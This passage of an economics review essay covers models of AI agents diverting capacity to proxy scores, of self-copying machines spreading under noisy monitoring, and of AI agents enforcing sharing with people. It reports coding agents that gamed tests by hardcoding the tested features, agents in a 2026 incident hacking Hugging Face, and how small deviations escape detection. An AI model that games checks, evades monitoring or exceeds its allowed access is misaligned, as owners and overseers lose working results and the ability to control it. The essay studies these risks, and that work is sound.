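With these numbers, the economy is extremely fragile. If agents diverted a tenth of their capacity, there would be a 39% chance of losing 99% of output. Pinter also derives a condition that guarantees a single outcome whatever the proxy weight. With the other parameters unchanged, this condition holds as long as a common loss leaves people with at least 42% of output. The example therefore shows that prices can fail to prevent a collapse, but not how likely a collapse is.

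### Why owners may install too much AI

Pinter next lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install, with each extra unit costing more than the last. An owner correctly predicts what their own agent will do with more capacity but treats wages and the chance of a common loss as fixed. When all owners expand together, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and diversion more tempting. The added diversion then raises the chance of a common loss.

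Pinter illustrates this with a milder risk, in which a loss destroys half of output. Owners install 1 unit of capacity each, but human welfare would be highest at about 0.86. At 1 unit, an individual owner expects the agent to divert 31% of any additional capacity. The share rises to 36% when every firm expands and wages and risk adjust. The last unit installed costs 0.200 in units of welfare and brings people a benefit of only 0.141.

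About three quarters of that gap comes from the higher chance of losing output. As with pollution, each owner ignores the harm to others. Higher wages account for about a fifth, and the rest comes from the way risk weakens the agents' interest in profit. The wage part would disappear if owners had to hire workers before the agents divided their capacity, but the other two parts would still make owners overinvest.

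With two sectors, owners can install too little AI capacity. Suppose the economy combines software with consumer devices, and device makers add AI capacity to produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for software agents, and they move some of their existing capacity from diversion back to it. Device makers pay for the expansion but do not receive the benefit of this shift.

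In Pinter's example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents about 0.25%. Expanding software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 per unit added and lowers human welfare, while expanding device capacity lowers total diversion by 0.021 per unit added and raises welfare. A small tax on AI capacity would therefore raise welfare if it fell on software and lower it if it fell on devices. An equal tax on both would still raise welfare, because the gain from taxing software is larger than the loss from taxing devices.

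The two-sector result is sensitive to two assumptions. It disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, which in this model means an elasticity of substitution of 3.5 or more. It also requires device agents' gains from further diversion to fall almost immediately. In the example, those gains halve after the agents have diverted 0.0001 units out of a capacity of about 0.41. When Pinter raises the amount diverted before gains halve to 0.03, adding device capacity lowers welfare. Changing the weights on the proxy scores makes less difference, since expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations Pinter tried.

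### Verification and its side effects

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. Pinter models this as spending that reduces the proxy weight ψ. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification as a public good, since unverified agents put other people at risk. Pinter's model includes that spillover, but also an effect in the opposite direction.

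Each owner calculates the benefit of verification at the current wage. When all of them verify more, useful AI work expands and wages rise, so useful work becomes less profitable than each owner had assumed. Agents then shift some of their capacity back to diversion. If there were no common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, and people would gain from a small coordinated cut. With common risk, verification also makes a loss less likely, and either effect can be larger. More verification therefore reduces diversion but may not leave people better off after they pay for it.

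Moving money from AI capacity to verification avoids the problem. In Pinter's numerical example, each firm installs about 1.20 units of capacity, and its agent does 0.75 units of useful work and diverts 0.44. If firms raise verification intensity by 0.1 and cut capacity by about 0.054, total spending stays roughly the same. The proxy weight falls by about a tenth, which is just enough for the agent to take the whole cut out of diversion, so useful work stays at 0.75 and diversion drops to about 0.39. Wages barely change because useful output has not expanded, and the chance of a common loss falls. Pinter proves that a small shift of this kind raises human welfare if owners had previously chosen both kinds of spending in their own interest, as long as agents divert something and the risk feedback is not strong enough to make the outcome unstable.

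The proof assumes that spending on checks weakens the agent's pursuit of the proxy, but in practice the checks can become the proxy. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests run on a demonstration program that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests.

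In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests but not read the test code. Seven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests with part of the library missing or unused, because the agents had put the tested features directly into the demonstration program. In one run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and the program still passed all 29 resizing tests. In two of the seven runs, the researchers had told the agents to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.

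This looks a lot like diversion, since the agents used computing time on a copy that nobody had asked for. The result also suggests that the kind of verification matters more than the amount. If an agent can run a check during the work, it can aim to pass that check, while an audit afterwards can reveal whether the owner received what they wanted. Ma and colleagues studied one task and two agents, and they leave open how common the behaviour is.

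### Parameter estimates from AI models

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy or how strongly they value proxy scores. As a rough substitute, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. Each model gave three assessments of a hypothetical British economy with 10,000 identical software firms, all using the same coding agent for 1,000 hours each over a year.

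The questions covered how strongly the agents would value the proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep after such a loss. Pinter defined a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5% of output. Most answers to the first question were diversion rates for a world without common risk, which Pinter converted into proxy weights.

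The central estimates of that diversion rate ranged from 1% to 6.5%. The models' estimates of the chance of a common loss if a tenth of capacity were diverted ranged from 0.5% to 2.5%, and of the share of income people would keep after such a loss, from 80% to 90%. With these inputs, the economy has only one possible outcome in each of the twelve cases. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. In the worst of the twelve cases, expected consumption is only about 0.9% lower than it would be with no diversion.

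Diversion is low mainly because the AI models assumed it would be. Pinter acknowledges this and notes that the calculation contributes only the size of the feedback and the number of possible outcomes. The loss to people is small partly because Pinter set the exponent on AI at 0.1, so losing a tenth of useful AI work reduces output by only about 1%. In an economy that relied more on AI, the same diversion would reduce output more.

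The pessimistic answers were much worse. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply a common loss, with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter constructed a case with three possible outcomes by combining values from within the ranges in one response. None of the models' responses contained that combination, and the exercise gives no probability for it.

The twelve assessments are weak evidence for several reasons. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of the models. Some models counted gaming tests inside a firm as diversion, while others counted only actions that affected shared systems, so they were not all estimating the same quantity. The models also learned from overlapping material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts, and they were judging systems much like themselves. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026)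 found that the ranges language models give are severely overconfident and that more reasoning effort does not consistently help. The true values may therefore lie outside the reported ranges more often than the models suggest.

Pinter proposes estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to reward rules and market prices. Researchers have begun to build tests that could supply some of this data. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents follow the rules when economic incentives favour breaking them, and separates the effect of the incentives from task difficulty.

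### Assumptions that could change the result

The possibility of a collapse depends on the assumption that a common loss does not lower the proxy score. In an appendix, Pinter lets part of the loss carry through to the score. If all of it does, the feedback disappears, and in the example with three outcomes, agents would divert about 1.4% of capacity and people could expect to consume 0.93. The middle and high outcomes would both disappear from that example even if a common loss cut the proxy score by only about 30%.

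Whether a disaster would lower a real agent's score depends on the agent's goal. An agent that aims to pass today's test loses nothing if the economy collapses next month, but one that aims to keep scoring highly for years needs working data centres and so has a reason to avoid the collapse. If the common loss were a seizure of resources by AI agents, however, their scores might rise when people lost their income, which would make the feedback stronger than in Pinter's model.

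Firms in the model also cannot produce anything without AI. As useful AI work approaches zero, the value of one more unit grows without limit, which guarantees that agents never divert everything. If firms had another way to produce, the last unit of useful AI would have a finite value, and full diversion would become possible. Pinter finds that full diversion is also possible when output rises in proportion to labour and useful AI together. Each agent then aims to divert a fixed amount of AI capacity. If its firm has less than that, the agent diverts all of it, and the owner would do better to install none.

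Being able to produce without AI would also give people a fallback. In the high-diversion outcome, they expect to consume 0.015, so they would be better off without any AI if they could produce even 2% as much by other means. An individual firm would still have little reason to give up its agent, because doing so would hardly change the common risk, and a loss would hit the firm's output whether or not it used AI. To escape the bad outcome, firms would have to coordinate, or a government would have to make them.

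Pinter assumes that each agent acts alone, but many firms may rely on the same AI provider. A controller that directs the agents of many firms takes into account that diversion lowers the wages those firms pay, which makes it more attractive, but also that it endangers all their profits, which makes it less attractive. In the example with three outcomes, the second effect is so strong that a single controller of every agent would divert nothing. With little common risk, the same concentration would increase diversion. Either way, the controller still has to care about its clients' profits.

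The model also fixes the weight that agents give to profit, so it leaves out any change in their objectives over time, which is the subject of the next section. Some evidence suggests that markets can change how agents behave without an incentive the agents know about. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), one group of agents drifted towards using fewer tokens and giving less accurate answers, even though the researchers had not specified a reward, told the agents how payment worked or given them any feedback. If competition can also reduce the weight that agents place on their owners' profits, higher returns to useful work will restrain them less.

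## Selection for machines that produce more machines

Pinter holds the agents' objectives fixed and asks how prices change their behaviour. Ely and Szentes instead hold each machine's behaviour fixed, and the mix of machines changes because some make more copies of themselves than others. They conclude that unless buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, the only economy that resists invasion by slightly different machines is one in which people consume nothing.

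### The model and an example

A firm buys a machine that lasts one period, chooses how much electricity to give it, and sells what the machine makes. The AI that runs the machine follows a rule with one parameter, h. It makes new machines, each with a copy of the AI's software, until it has made h of them, and then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. People own the firms and the electricity, so they can unplug any machine, but they can't rewrite its software.

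Suppose H machines with E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output, and the electricity supply is 1. A single machine that gets e units of electricity then produces 4e/(1 + e), so more electricity always helps but never raises its output above 4. (One "machine" here can stand for a million identical ones.)

After replacing its machines, the economy has 4H/(H + 1) − H left for people to consume. An extra machine adds 4/(H + 1)² to output and takes 1 unit of output to replace, so consumption peaks when H is 1. Output is then 2, of which half replaces the machine and half goes to people.

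A machine with h = 1 produces exactly this result. The firm that runs it earns 1 from consumption goods and pays 1 for electricity. It also sells the new machine for what it paid for the old one, so it breaks even at any machine price. People receive the 1 that firms pay for electricity and spend it on the consumption goods.

The economy can also support three machines, but only if each gets a third of a unit of electricity. Each then produces just enough to replace itself.

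| | Efficient economy | Economy that only makes machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 3 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Output used to replace machines | 1 | 3 |
| Human consumption | 1 | 0 |
| Price of electricity | 1 | 0 |

Total output is 50% higher in the second economy. People still own all the electricity there, but it earns them nothing, because firms make only machines and nobody will pay for a machine that only makes more machines. People's share of output and the amount they receive are both zero, and no human owner has gained what the others lost.

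Ely and Szentes ask which of these economies could survive small errors in copying. Suppose a few machines, too few to affect prices, acquire a different value of h. The economy is evolutionarily stable if no such mutants can spread. An ordinary machine makes one copy of itself per generation in either economy, so mutants spread if they leave more than one working descendant each.

### When buyers can read the software

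With perfect transparency, machines with different values of h trade at different prices. Suppose any machine with h above 1 sells for nothing and every other machine sells for 1. A mutant with h = 1.01 would turn 1 unit of electricity into 1.01 worthless copies and 0.99 units of consumption goods. Its owner would lose 0.01, and would also lose money with any other amount of electricity, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged and it makes no copies. The efficient economy is therefore stable at these prices.

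Other prices would not protect it. If every kind of machine sold for 1, the same mutant would bring in 1.01 from copies and 0.99 from consumption goods, exactly covering the cost of the machine and its electricity. The owner would have no reason to unplug it, and the number of mutants would grow by 1% a generation. Before any mutants appear, both these prices and the protective ones clear every market. So transparency makes protective prices possible, but Ely and Szentes do not prove that a market would arrive at them.

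### When all machines look alike

If buyers know nothing about a machine's software, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The first welfare theorem no longer applies, because machines that affect the economy differently do not have separate prices. Both economies in the table are now competitive equilibria.

The efficient economy is unstable. Each machine in it produces 2 units of output, so a mutant with h = 1.5 makes one and a half copies of itself while the others make one, and its numbers grow by half every generation. The machine-only economy is stable because each machine has only enough electricity to produce one unit of output, so no mutant can make more than one copy. An efficient machine that appeared in this economy would use all its output to make a single copy of itself. It would survive without spreading, and people would still have nothing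 to consume.

### When buyers get a noisy reading

The main theorem covers the case between these two. Before buying a machine, the buyer sees a reading of how many machines its maker produced. The reading equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. Efficient machines make one copy each, so their readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers believe all machines are efficient and treat every reading in that range alike. A higher reading cannot come from an efficient machine, so it reveals a mutant.

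To show that mutants can spread, Ely and Szentes assume the worst for them, which is that owners destroy all the copies whenever the reading is too high. A mutant makes h copies, and they survive if h plus the error is at most 1 + a. Write G(x) for the probability that the error is no larger than x. The mutant's growth factor is then at least

h × G(1 + a − h).

At h = 1 this equals G(a), which is 1, since the error never exceeds a. The question is whether it rises or falls as h goes slightly above 1. Its slope is

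G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the error, meaning how thickly its probability is spread around each value. At h = 1 the slope is 1 − g(a). Ely and Szentes assume that the density has no jumps, and since errors above a never happen, it must fall to zero at a. The slope is therefore 1, and some mutant with h slightly above 1 leaves more than one surviving copy. The argument works for any a above zero, so making the readings more precise never makes the efficient economy stable. The machine-only economy remains stable for the same reason as before.

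If errors follow a triangular distribution from −0.1 to 0.1, with small errors common and errors near either limit rare, a mutant with h = 1.01 gets a revealing reading 0.5% of the time. Its growth factor is at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.00495 per generation, an increase of about 0.5%. A mutant with h = 1.05 would get a revealing reading 12.5% of the time and could die out. The theorem therefore concerns very small deviations, which spread because they are rarely detected.

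The proof comes from the January 2024 version. Ely (2025) presented the same conclusion in *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025*. Pinter cites another version, dated 10 December 2025, which may differ in its details. Hadfield and Koh mention the result as one way AI agents in production might worsen the price distortions that biased shopping agents cause.

### Speed and damage

The theorem describes a possible long-run state of the economy but not how long it would take to reach. Mutants growing by 0.5% a generation would need about 930 generations to go from 0.1% of all machines to 10%. If the errors were ten times smaller, the fastest growth the proof guarantees would be a hundred times slower, at 0.005%, and the same spread would take about 92,000 generations. Better monitoring could therefore greatly delay the problem without removing it. These growth rates are minimums, however, and larger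 mutants could spread much faster if owners kept some of the machines with suspicious readings.

A generation in the model is the time it takes to use up a machine and build its replacement. That might be several years for a data centre, while a program could copy itself onto existing computers in minutes. But copying a program doesn't create hardware, so it would not drain output in the way the model describes unless the copies also took over decisions about what to build.

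The damage depends heavily on what owners do with surplus machines. Suppose mutants with h = 1.01 have replaced all the efficient machines in the example. If owners keep powering every machine, the number of machines grows by 1% a generation. After about 70 generations, the number has doubled and consumption has fallen to roughly 0.65. After about 110 generations, people get nothing. If owners instead scrap the surplus to hold the number of machines steady, consumption settles at 0.99.

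With scrapping, only a long series of further invasions would ruin people. Consumption would be 0.60 if all machines had h = 1.5, and 0.34 if they had h = 2. Ely and Szentes say that free disposal would make the analysis more cumbersome without changing it qualitatively, and they may well be right about where the process ends. But people would have much longer to notice that their consumption was falling, and the model lets them respond only through the prices they pay and the electricity they buy.

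### How detection could stop the invasion

The proof relies on the density of errors falling to zero at its edge. The table compares this kind of error with one that is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. In both cases, owners again destroy every machine with a reading above 1.1.

| Copies per mutant (h) | Revealed, triangular errors | Growth, triangular errors | Revealed, uniform errors | Growth, uniform errors |
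|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | +0.4% | 2.5% | −2% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% | 5% | −4% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% | 10% | −8% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% | 25% | −21% |

With uniform errors, every mutant dies out, because halving a mutant's surplus halves both its advantage in making copies and the chance of a revealing reading. With triangular errors, halving the surplus still halves the copying advantage but cuts the chance of a revealing reading to a quarter, so for a mutant with a small enough surplus, the copying advantage outweighs the risk of detection.

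In general, the proof holds if the density of the errors at their upper edge is below 1 and fails if it is above 1. For uniform errors between −a and a, the density is 1/(2a), so the proof fails whenever a is less than 0.5. Its failure does not guarantee a stable efficient economy, because owners might not destroy the machines with revealing readings. If they always do, the economy is safe from mutants of any size.

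The assumption about buyers seems stranger when errors follow a bell curve. A bell curve has no upper or lower limit, so an efficient machine could produce any reading, however unlikely. Buyers who are certain that every machine is efficient would therefore never reject one. A mutant with h = 1.5 would grow by 50% a generation even if the typical error were a thousandth of a unit and its readings were absurdly high. Real buyers would surely become suspicious at much less extreme readings.

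Scrapping machines on suspicion helps a great deal in the triangular example. Suppose owners scrap every machine whose reading is as high as those of the top 0.5% of efficient machines. This cutoff removes 2% of mutants that make 1% more copies. Those mutants then shrink by about 0.5% a generation relative to efficient machines, where before they grew by 0.5%. Owners would need slightly more copies from each efficient machine to replace the ones they scrap, and people would lose about half a percent of their consumption, which is a small loss compared with a total collapse.

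A competitive market might not scrap machines with high readings, however. In the model, a buyer who believes that all machines are efficient has no reason to scrap one because of a high reading, and everyone shares the benefit of slowing down mutants. Buyers who expected some mutants might pay less for machines with high readings, which would partly slow the mutants down. A regulator could also impose a cutoff on readings.

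Occasional exact inspections would work too. Suppose inspectors measured the true h of a random 1% of machines and destroyed the mutants they found. Every mutant in the triangular example would then decline, as long as owners also acted on revealing readings. But the inspectors would have to distinguish an AI that makes 1.001 copies from one that makes 1. If an inspection gave only another noisy reading, with errors that taper off as in the original proof, small mutants could escape it as well.

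### Contracts and rising costs

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen commented on an early draft by Ely and Szentes and suggested, among other changes, dropping the model's assumption of constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for powerful machines to keep reproducing. But machines in the model already face rising costs in one sense, because they share a fixed supply of electricity. In the example, output per machine falls from 2 to 1 as the number of machines triples. This decline stops the growth, but only once nothing is left for people. Rising costs would protect human consumption if they stopped the growth earlier, for example by making it too expensive for owners to power large numbers of new machines.

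Cowen also proposed a wider range of contracts between people and machines, because the model's only human strategy seemed to be destroying mutants on detection. A contract could work with AI agents that respond to rewards, such as those in the mechanism design research discussed earlier. It would not affect the machines in this model, which follow a fixed copying rule and have no preferences. If an agent's response to rewards can change between generations, selection could favour agents that ignore a penalty on expansion.

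A third suggestion was to consider mutants that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. If different machines need different inputs, one kind might crowd out another that uses the same chips, without affecting the supply of consumption goods. The human share would then depend on which machines were crowded out.

### Where the software comes from

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues published in 2023, sets out the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must propagate faster than others. The paper notes that various technologies meet these conditions and that AI systems can too. Exact copying would remove the differences between AI systems, and central control over software would weaken the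 inheritance of characteristics.

Biological copying always introduces errors, but a computer can compare a copied program with the original bit by bit and reject it if anything has changed. If every machine started with h = 1 and every copy were perfect, no mutants would arise and the instability of the efficient economy would never matter. Exact copying helps less once a mutant exists, because it preserves the mutant's software too. It also can't stop someone from writing a self-promoting program on purpose.

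Inheritance is a more questionable assumption. Each machine in the model installs its own software on the hardware it makes. A robot that builds other robots today would more likely leave them blank for a manufacturer to load with an approved program. A faulty robot might then build too many robots, but the new ones would not inherit its fault. Owners could also recover from an invasion by reinstalling the original program, but the model assumes that people cannot change a machine's software.

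Under central installation, selection acts on successive models, because developers keep replacing their models with new ones that differ from the last. Ely and Szentes are referring to this when they give the use of AI to train other AI as a present-day example of reproduction. If an AI system helps to choose the training data or the design of its successor, it can pass on a tendency without copying any code, so a bit-by-bit comparison would not find it. There would be few generations, but each could involve a much larger change than a copying error.

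### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competing companies and armies will hand more and more human roles to AI agents, and that this competition will produce successive generations of agents that deceive others and gain power. If these agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future. Ely and Szentes point out that their model contains no such contest. Its machines only help people produce things, yet human consumption still collapses.

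Hendrycks's argument is about future selection, which could act on an AI system after its release even if its designers gave it no survival instinct. An essay version of *The Selfish Machine* quotes a common reply from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that addresses only past selection. He says that AI systems never went through natural selection and so did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that AI systems may be under selection but questions whether this would make them selfish. People decide which systems to keep and can choose traits they like, such as docility, obedience and a lack of aggression. This resembles animal domestication more than evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think even a ruthless market might not favour selfish traits if intelligent planners do the selecting.

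Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". In evolutionary biology, a trait is selfish if it helps its bearer to leave more copies, whatever the bearer's motives. Friendliness in a dog is selfish in this sense if it makes people want to breed the dog, and so is good customer service in an AI model if it helps the model to spread. Selection for AI systems that spread therefore harms people only if what helps a system to spread is also bad for people, as extra copies are in Ely and Szentes's model.

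In that model, people already select the machines, since firms decide which ones get electricity. This doesn't protect them, because a buyer with noisy readings can't tell which machine makes 1% too many copies, whereas a farmer can tell which dog bites. Domestication should therefore work better against open disobedience than against a slight bias towards expansion. It might even favour systems that appear docile during tests. But repeated testing and retraining give AI developers far more control than any animal breeder has had.

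Buyers may also select for traits that don't serve the general good. A company will prefer an AI agent that obeys it and expands its business, even if the expansion uses up land or energy that other people need. Such an agent would be perfectly domesticated, and the gains would go to its human owners. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that people as a group would keep their share of output than that most people's incomes would hold up.

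Shared software makes human selection more powerful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human responses as part of what determines how fast AI systems reproduce. It starts from the observation that copies of an AI share their weights (the numbers set in training) and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose a line of AI systems grows by 20% in each of nine periods, and in the tenth people discover a fault and remove 90% of the copies. That leaves the line at 1.2⁹ × 0.1, or about 52% of its starting size. If each copy instead had an independent one-in-ten chance each period of facing the same 90% risk of removal, the line would grow by an average of 9% a period. A recall that hits every copy together can therefore shrink a line that would otherwise grow, provided that people find the fault.

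### Whether AI systems could go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems reproduced on their own without human supervision, they would compete in a truly Darwinian way and could pose a grave danger to human societies. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that return to the wild.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI is becoming capable of evolution. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), their paper suggests that "evolvable AI" might cause a major evolutionary transition, of which there have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Boudry took a calmer view of the paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

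The three scientists distinguish AI that people breed from AI that evolves in an ecosystem, where nobody sets the criteria for survival. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses their claim that some current techniques are moving closer to the second kind. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. Boudry notes that experiments with open-ended evolution have run in sandboxes, which isolate the evolving programs from the outside world.

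The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation and inheritance, but its developers chose the tests, so it is still closer to breeding. The tests measure coding ability, not docility or a tendency to expand. Breeding on a benchmark score could produce agents that are good at passing benchmarks, much as the coding agents described earlier passed their tests without finishing the library. An unwanted trait could also spread if it happened to raise the score.

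There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Chassang, whose own model removes human control, notes that official reports on the incident do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. They did use a shared message board to pass discoveries, and one agent's mistaken reading of its task, to other agents. Ideas that spread this way need no new hardware and leave the software unchanged, so counting machines or comparing their code would not detect them.

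## Whether AI agents can hold one another to sharing with people

In Ely and Szentes's model, owners cannot tell which machines expand too much, and selection continues until people consume nothing. Chassang considers a worse case, in which people no longer control production at all, but AI agents need one another to produce anything. Agents could refuse to deal with those that keep everything for themselves. People might then go on receiving part of the output even after some agents had abandoned their instructions, as some did in the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

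### The farming game

In Chassang's game, an AI agent manages each farm. Half the farms grow barley and the other half grow hops. Each round, an agent plants a crop, then meets a random partner from the other half. The two get beer only if both agree to trade. Each agent then splits its beer between people and expansion. At the end of the round, some farms close and the same number open. Each new farm goes to an existing farm and inherits its rules. An existing farm's chance of getting a new one is proportional to the beer it invested in expansion.

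The number of farms never changes, so investment doesn't increase the next round's beer and only determines whose rules spread. People could drink all the beer without reducing future output, so everything the agents invest is wasted from the human point of view. In a real economy, investment usually adds capacity, so expansion would be less wasteful than in the game.

The agents' rules are short written constitutions, which a language model interprets at each decision. Chassang compares four:

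- An altruist returns at least half of its beer to people and avoids rotten seeds, which produce nothing. It trades with anyone.
- An enforcer also refuses any partner that does not commit to returning at least 40%.
- A norm enforcer also refuses partners that are not selective about their own partners, and requires them to have a rule like this one.
- A pragmatic norm enforcer has similar rules but relaxes them when little beer is going to people.

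### How sharing unravels

In the mathematical version, every successful trade gives each farm one unit of beer. An altruist sends half of its unit to people and invests the other half, while a selfish farm trades with anyone, sends nothing to people, and invests the whole unit. The selfish farm therefore wins new farms at twice the altruist's rate. If 40 of 100 farms changed hands each round and each type won its expected share, one selfish farm among 99 altruists would grow into a majority in about 15 rounds.

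Enforcers stop this at first, because a lone selfish farm among them finds no partner and makes no beer. But an altruist does just as well among enforcers as they do, because everyone trades with it and its willingness to trade with selfish farms makes no difference while there are none. Altruists can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than half of the population, a selfish farm can get more than 0.5 units on average by trading with them. That is more than the sharing farms invest, so selfish farms spread.

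Adding another rule does not solve the problem. Suppose farms also refuse to partner with any farm that accepts selfish partners. No rule penalizes a farm for dropping this new requirement, so a farm that drops it loses no partners and may gain some. Chassang proves that every finite chain of enforcement has this weakness. The proof shows that nothing restores the last rule once farms start to drop it, but the decline may be slow. An all-selfish population, by contrast, is stable, since a farm that shares has less to invest and a farm that refuses partners makes less beer.

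*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes the same gap in a different setting. Agents read one another's strategies, written in ordinary prose, and decide whether to split a sum of money or keep it. When no selfish strategy is present, a strategy that always shares earns exactly as much as those that share only with other sharers. The strategy most like a norm enforcer closes the gap by also punishing strategies that share with exploiters. In a tournament of nine strategies, it refused to share with six, although only one of those never shared with anybody. It still came second, so a harsh rule can benefit the agent that follows it while penalizing many agents that were willing to cooperate.

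### A rule that enforces itself

Chassang's norm enforcer ends the chain with a rule that refers to itself. Dropping any part of the constitution, including this rule, counts as breaking the constitution, and a farm that does so loses its partners. These mutants can trade only with one another, so if they make up a fraction u of all farms, each gets at most u units of beer on average. A norm enforcer gets 1 − u and, if it sends a fraction s to people, invests (1 − s)(1 − u). It outgrows the mutants as long as u is below (1 − s)/(2 − s), which is one third when s is one half.

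A population can therefore resist any small invasion and still be overrun, because repeated mutation and chance eventually push the share of selfish farms past a third. Recovery is harder, because norm enforcers spread only once they hold more than two thirds of the farms.

To calculate the long-run result, Chassang considers N farms of just two types, selfish farms and enforcers, and replaces one farm at a time. Mutations are very rare and equally likely in either direction. One selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers with probability (1/(2 − s))^(N−1), and one enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1). The fraction of time that the population spends as all enforcers is then

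(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

With ten farms and s at one half, the two takeover probabilities are about 2.6% and 0.005%, and enforcers hold the population about 0.2% of the time. A less generous rule would last longer. If enforcers sent a tenth of their beer to people, they would hold the population about 28% of the time, and people would receive 2.8% of the beer on average instead of 0.1%.

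However, the formula does not give the time until selfish farms take over. With 100 farms and s at one half, a single selfish mutant has less than one chance in 100 million billion of taking over. If mutations really were rare, a large population of norm enforcers could last longer than any period people care about. It would collapse quickly only if mutations were frequent enough for many selfish farms to appear at once.

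### Enforcing only in a clear majority

A strict norm enforcer does worst when it is in the minority, because it turns away most partners and gives away half of the little beer it makes. Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this by behaving like selfish farms until they are common. In one of Chassang's numerical examples, they start refusing to partner with other types when they reach 50% of the population, start sharing at 85%, and share half of their beer at 95% and above. The table shows how much beer each farm would invest on average under those thresholds.

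| Enforcers' share of farms | Strict enforcer | Selfish farm facing strict enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish farm facing pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 96% | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

A pragmatic farm never invests less than a selfish one. Chassang proves that, when this holds and mutations are rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time, and people then receive their full share. This bound is conservative. With 30 farms and the thresholds in the table, the same method shows that the population is entirely selfish less than a millionth of the time.

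This resilience leaves people worse off during bad periods. At 60%, strict enforcers would still be sending them beer, while pragmatic enforcers would send none. Mutations could also delete the sharing rule during such a period, because a farm that never uses the rule neither gains nor loses by having it, so selection doesn't preserve it. The two-type model leaves this possibility out because its farms are either fully pragmatic or fully selfish.

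### The game with language models

Chassang also ran the game with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and each constitution got ten runs with matching random seeds. All farms in a run began with the same constitution. Forty farms were new each round. Each farm also had a 25% chance per round of having the model rewrite one of its rules from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. After that, the model revised the whole constitution, which was also the agent's only memory of which seeds grew well.

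| | Altruist | Enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic norm enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer that people received | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Beer that people received | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Beer invested in expansion | 14,645 | 12,376 | 9,562 | 8,828 |
| Total beer | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Successful trades | 99.1% | 91.8% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

Enforcement raised the human share but reduced output. Farms that started as norm enforcers grew as much barley and hops as the altruists, but refused so many trades that they made 23% less beer. They gave people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but almost the same amount. Pragmatic enforcers also lost a lot of beer to refusals, but people still received 83% more from them than from altruists. The pragmatic enforcers' advantage over the other two kinds of enforcer is fairly well supported, since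 a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the constitutions made no difference.

Sharing declined under all four constitutions. Over the last 20 rounds, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers returned only about 6% of their beer to people. Pragmatic enforcers returned more throughout, but their share fell too. If altruists had kept to their original rule, people would have received about 8,500 units, roughly twice what they got from pragmatic enforcers. Few constitutions became purely selfish, but their commitments to people weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about growth and seeds. Many farms kept refusing partners after most of the sharing had stopped, which wasted beer and did little for people.

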